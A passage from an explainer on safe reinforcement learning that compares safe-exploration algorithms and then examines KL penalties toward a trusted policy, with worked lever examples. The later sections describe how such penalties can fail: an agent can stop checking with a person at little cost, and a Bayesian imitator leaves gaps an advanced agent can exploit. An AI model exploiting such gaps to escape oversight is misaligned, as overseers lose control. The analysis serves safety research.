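Wachi and Sui tested this on real terrain data from Mars, laid out as a 40 by 30 grid. The agent earned 78 per cent of the reward available to a planner that knew everything in advance, compared with 49 per cent without the stopping rule. Neither the agent nor the older methods in the comparison, which also kept to a safe region, took any unsafe actions. The test did not include an unconstrained explorer, which would have shown how dangerous the terrain was.

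ActSafe, which stayed within its limits on a simulated pendulum and cart, also separates the two attitudes. As and colleagues have it seek the experience from which it expects to learn most, subject to a pessimistic limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\max_{f\in\mathcal Q}\; J_{\text{uncertainty}}(\pi,f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f'\in\mathcal Q} J_{\text{cost}}(\pi,f')\le d.$$

Here $\mathcal Q$ is the set of plausible world-models, $J_{\text{uncertainty}}$ adds up the model's epistemic uncertainty along the agent's path, $J_{\text{cost}}$ is the expected total cost of unsafe behaviour in an episode, and $d$ is the highest cost allowed. Exploration also helps with safety, because an agent that knows the effects of its actions more precisely can show more policies to be safe. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to pursuing the task reward under the same cost limit.

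Suppose entering the trap costs 1 and the limit $d$ is 0.01. If SURE-TRAP is among the plausible models, the worst-case cost of a pull is 1, so the agent stays, no matter how much it would learn from a pull. But the limit applies to *expected* cost, so an agent that knows it is in RARE-TRAP may pull ten times per episode. Over 100 episodes, it has a 63 per cent chance of falling into the trap at least once.

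As and colleagues prove that ActSafe keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode with high probability. The proof requires that some policies are known to be safe from the start, that the dynamics and costs vary smoothly, and that the uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that $\mathcal Q$ contains the true environment with the stated probability.

Neural networks don't meet these conditions automatically. When the agent learned from camera images, As and colleagues used a small ensemble of networks as $\mathcal Q$. They considered it impractical to ensure safety with an untrained network, so they first let each agent collect data for 200,000 steps without penalising unsafe behaviour. ActSafe then violated the limits much less than its competitors, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them. On three harder tasks with rare rewards, it broke the limit only once and did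 much better than a version that didn't seek information. In those tasks at least, pessimism about safety did not prevent useful exploration.

The warm-up represents data collection under supervision and makes up less than 5 per cent of the data. But it could be the most dangerous part for an agent with a single life. If each step had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the robot, 18 per cent of robots would not survive 200,000 steps.

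### The case for early boldness

An agent may have no safe starting point at all. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, argue that such an agent should explore boldly at first, so that it soon learns which actions are unsafe and can avoid them afterwards. Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, is optimistic about safety as well as reward. It picks the action with the highest value of

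$$Q(s,a)-Z\max\{\hat g(s,a),\,0\},$$

where $Q$ is an optimistic estimate of future reward and $\hat g$ is the lowest plausible cost. A positive cost means that the action is unsafe. The weight $Z$ starts at 1, rises with every violation and is always at least as large as the number of the current episode. An action that might be safe carries no penalty. Once the evidence shows that it is unsafe, the penalty soon outweighs any reward it could bring.

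Wei and colleagues count every violation and don't let safe steps compensate for unsafe ones. If an agent violates the limit by 1 in half its episodes and stays within it by 1 in the rest, a measure that allows compensation gives a total of 0. By the strict measure, the total violation under LSVI-AE grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. Four times as many episodes roughly double the total, so violations become rarer but continue to accumulate. Wei and colleagues also prove that in some environments every algorithm accumulates violations at least this fast.

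In a simulated frozen lake with hazards, LSVI-AE earned about as much reward as an agent that ignored safety, with a much lower safety cost. It also did better than a standard method for limiting average safety cost, which hardly learned the task. The test did not include a cautious agent, so it doesn't show that boldness leads to fewer violations than caution would.

The argument also assumes that the agent can survive its mistakes. Every episode starts afresh, and every state must offer at least one safe action, though the agent doesn't know which one. In SURE-TRAP with restarts, LSVI-AE would learn from its fatal pulls and stop pulling, but without restarts its first pull would put it in the trap.

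| | Wachi and Sui | As and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic about | Reward | What the agent can learn, later reward | Reward and safety |
| Pessimistic about | Safety | Safety | Nothing |
| Needed in advance | A safe region, smoothness, known effects of actions | Safe policies, smoothness, calibrated uncertainty | A safe action in every state, which may be unknown |
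| Violations measured | None | None on pendulum and cart, few with images after the warm-up | Fewer than without constraints |

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers can also penalize an agent for behaving differently from a policy they trust. The usual penalty is the KL divergence from the agent's policy $\pi$ to the trusted policy $\pi_0$, so the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\tau\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)},$$

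where $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty. The best policy makes each action's probability proportional to $\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$. Rezaeifar and colleagues show that anti-exploration is a limiting case of this scheme, in which the trusted policy gives unfamiliar actions a low probability.

The penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability that the trusted policy gives an action, so it grows slowly as the action becomes less likely. If the trusted policy pulls the lever once in 1,000 times, the penalty for always pulling it is $\tau\ln 1000\approx 6.9\tau$. If the trusted policy pulls it once in a million times, the penalty only doubles. The penalty is infinite only for actions the trusted policy would never take.

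The penalty is also one-sided. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on training language models, notes that the penalty discourages outputs the trusted policy would rarely produce but doesn't discourage the agent from dropping things the trusted policy often does. For example, if the trusted policy checks with a person before half of its actions, an agent that never checks incurs a penalty of only $\tau\ln 2\approx0.7\tau$ per action. In *ARMOR*'s experiments, the penalty forced a choice between stability and improvement, and a very high weight suppressed every kind of deviation alike.

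In practice, $\pi_0$ is often a model trained to imitate people, so the penalty depends on how that model handles situations it hasn't seen. An overconfident imitator makes the penalty too strong. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports an experiment, on policies that output an average action plus random variation, in which the penalty exploded and training became unstable as the imitator's variance shrank towards 0. For a deviation of 0.1 from the imitator's average action, the penalty is about 0.5 at a variance of 0.01, but 5 at a variance of 0.001.

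The penalty can be too weak if the imitator represents its uncertainty accurately. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that if $\pi_0$ is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do, the penalty no longer reliably controls a sufficiently advanced agent. This is because the imitator assigns some probability to actions the person would never take, especially where it has few examples.

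To illustrate this with the lever, suppose the person would never pull it. The imitator starts with a uniform prior over the probability of a pull, so after watching the person stay $n$ times it predicts a pull with probability $1/(n+2)$. The agent wrongly believes that the lever leads to heaven, worth 10, while staying is worth 5. With $\tau=1$, the agent behaves as follows.

| Times the imitator has seen the person stay | Imitator's probability of a pull | Penalty for always pulling | Agent's probability of pulling |
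|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,002 | 6.9 | 13% |
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 2.5 | 93% |
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.7 | 99% |

If $\pi_0$ were the person's actual policy, the agent would never pull the lever. The imitator protects the agent least at a lever missing from its training data, where the agent most needs protection. Increasing $\tau$ would make the agent more cautious there, but would also restrict it more in familiar situations, where it could safely improve on the person.

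Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model by reinforcement learning with such a penalty. They found evidence that the problem may matter in practice, but acknowledged that 2024 systems were too weak to show the exact failure their theory describes.

"RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proposes replacing the principle in its title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The original principle allows an action if the person might take it, whereas the new one forbids an action if the person might *not* take it, so uncertainty about the person counts against an action. The proposal is theoretical. In every row of the table, it would stop the agent from pulling the lever. At a completely new lever, however, the imitator can't be sure that the person would stay either. Taken literally, the principle would rule out both actions, and the agent would need someone to ask.
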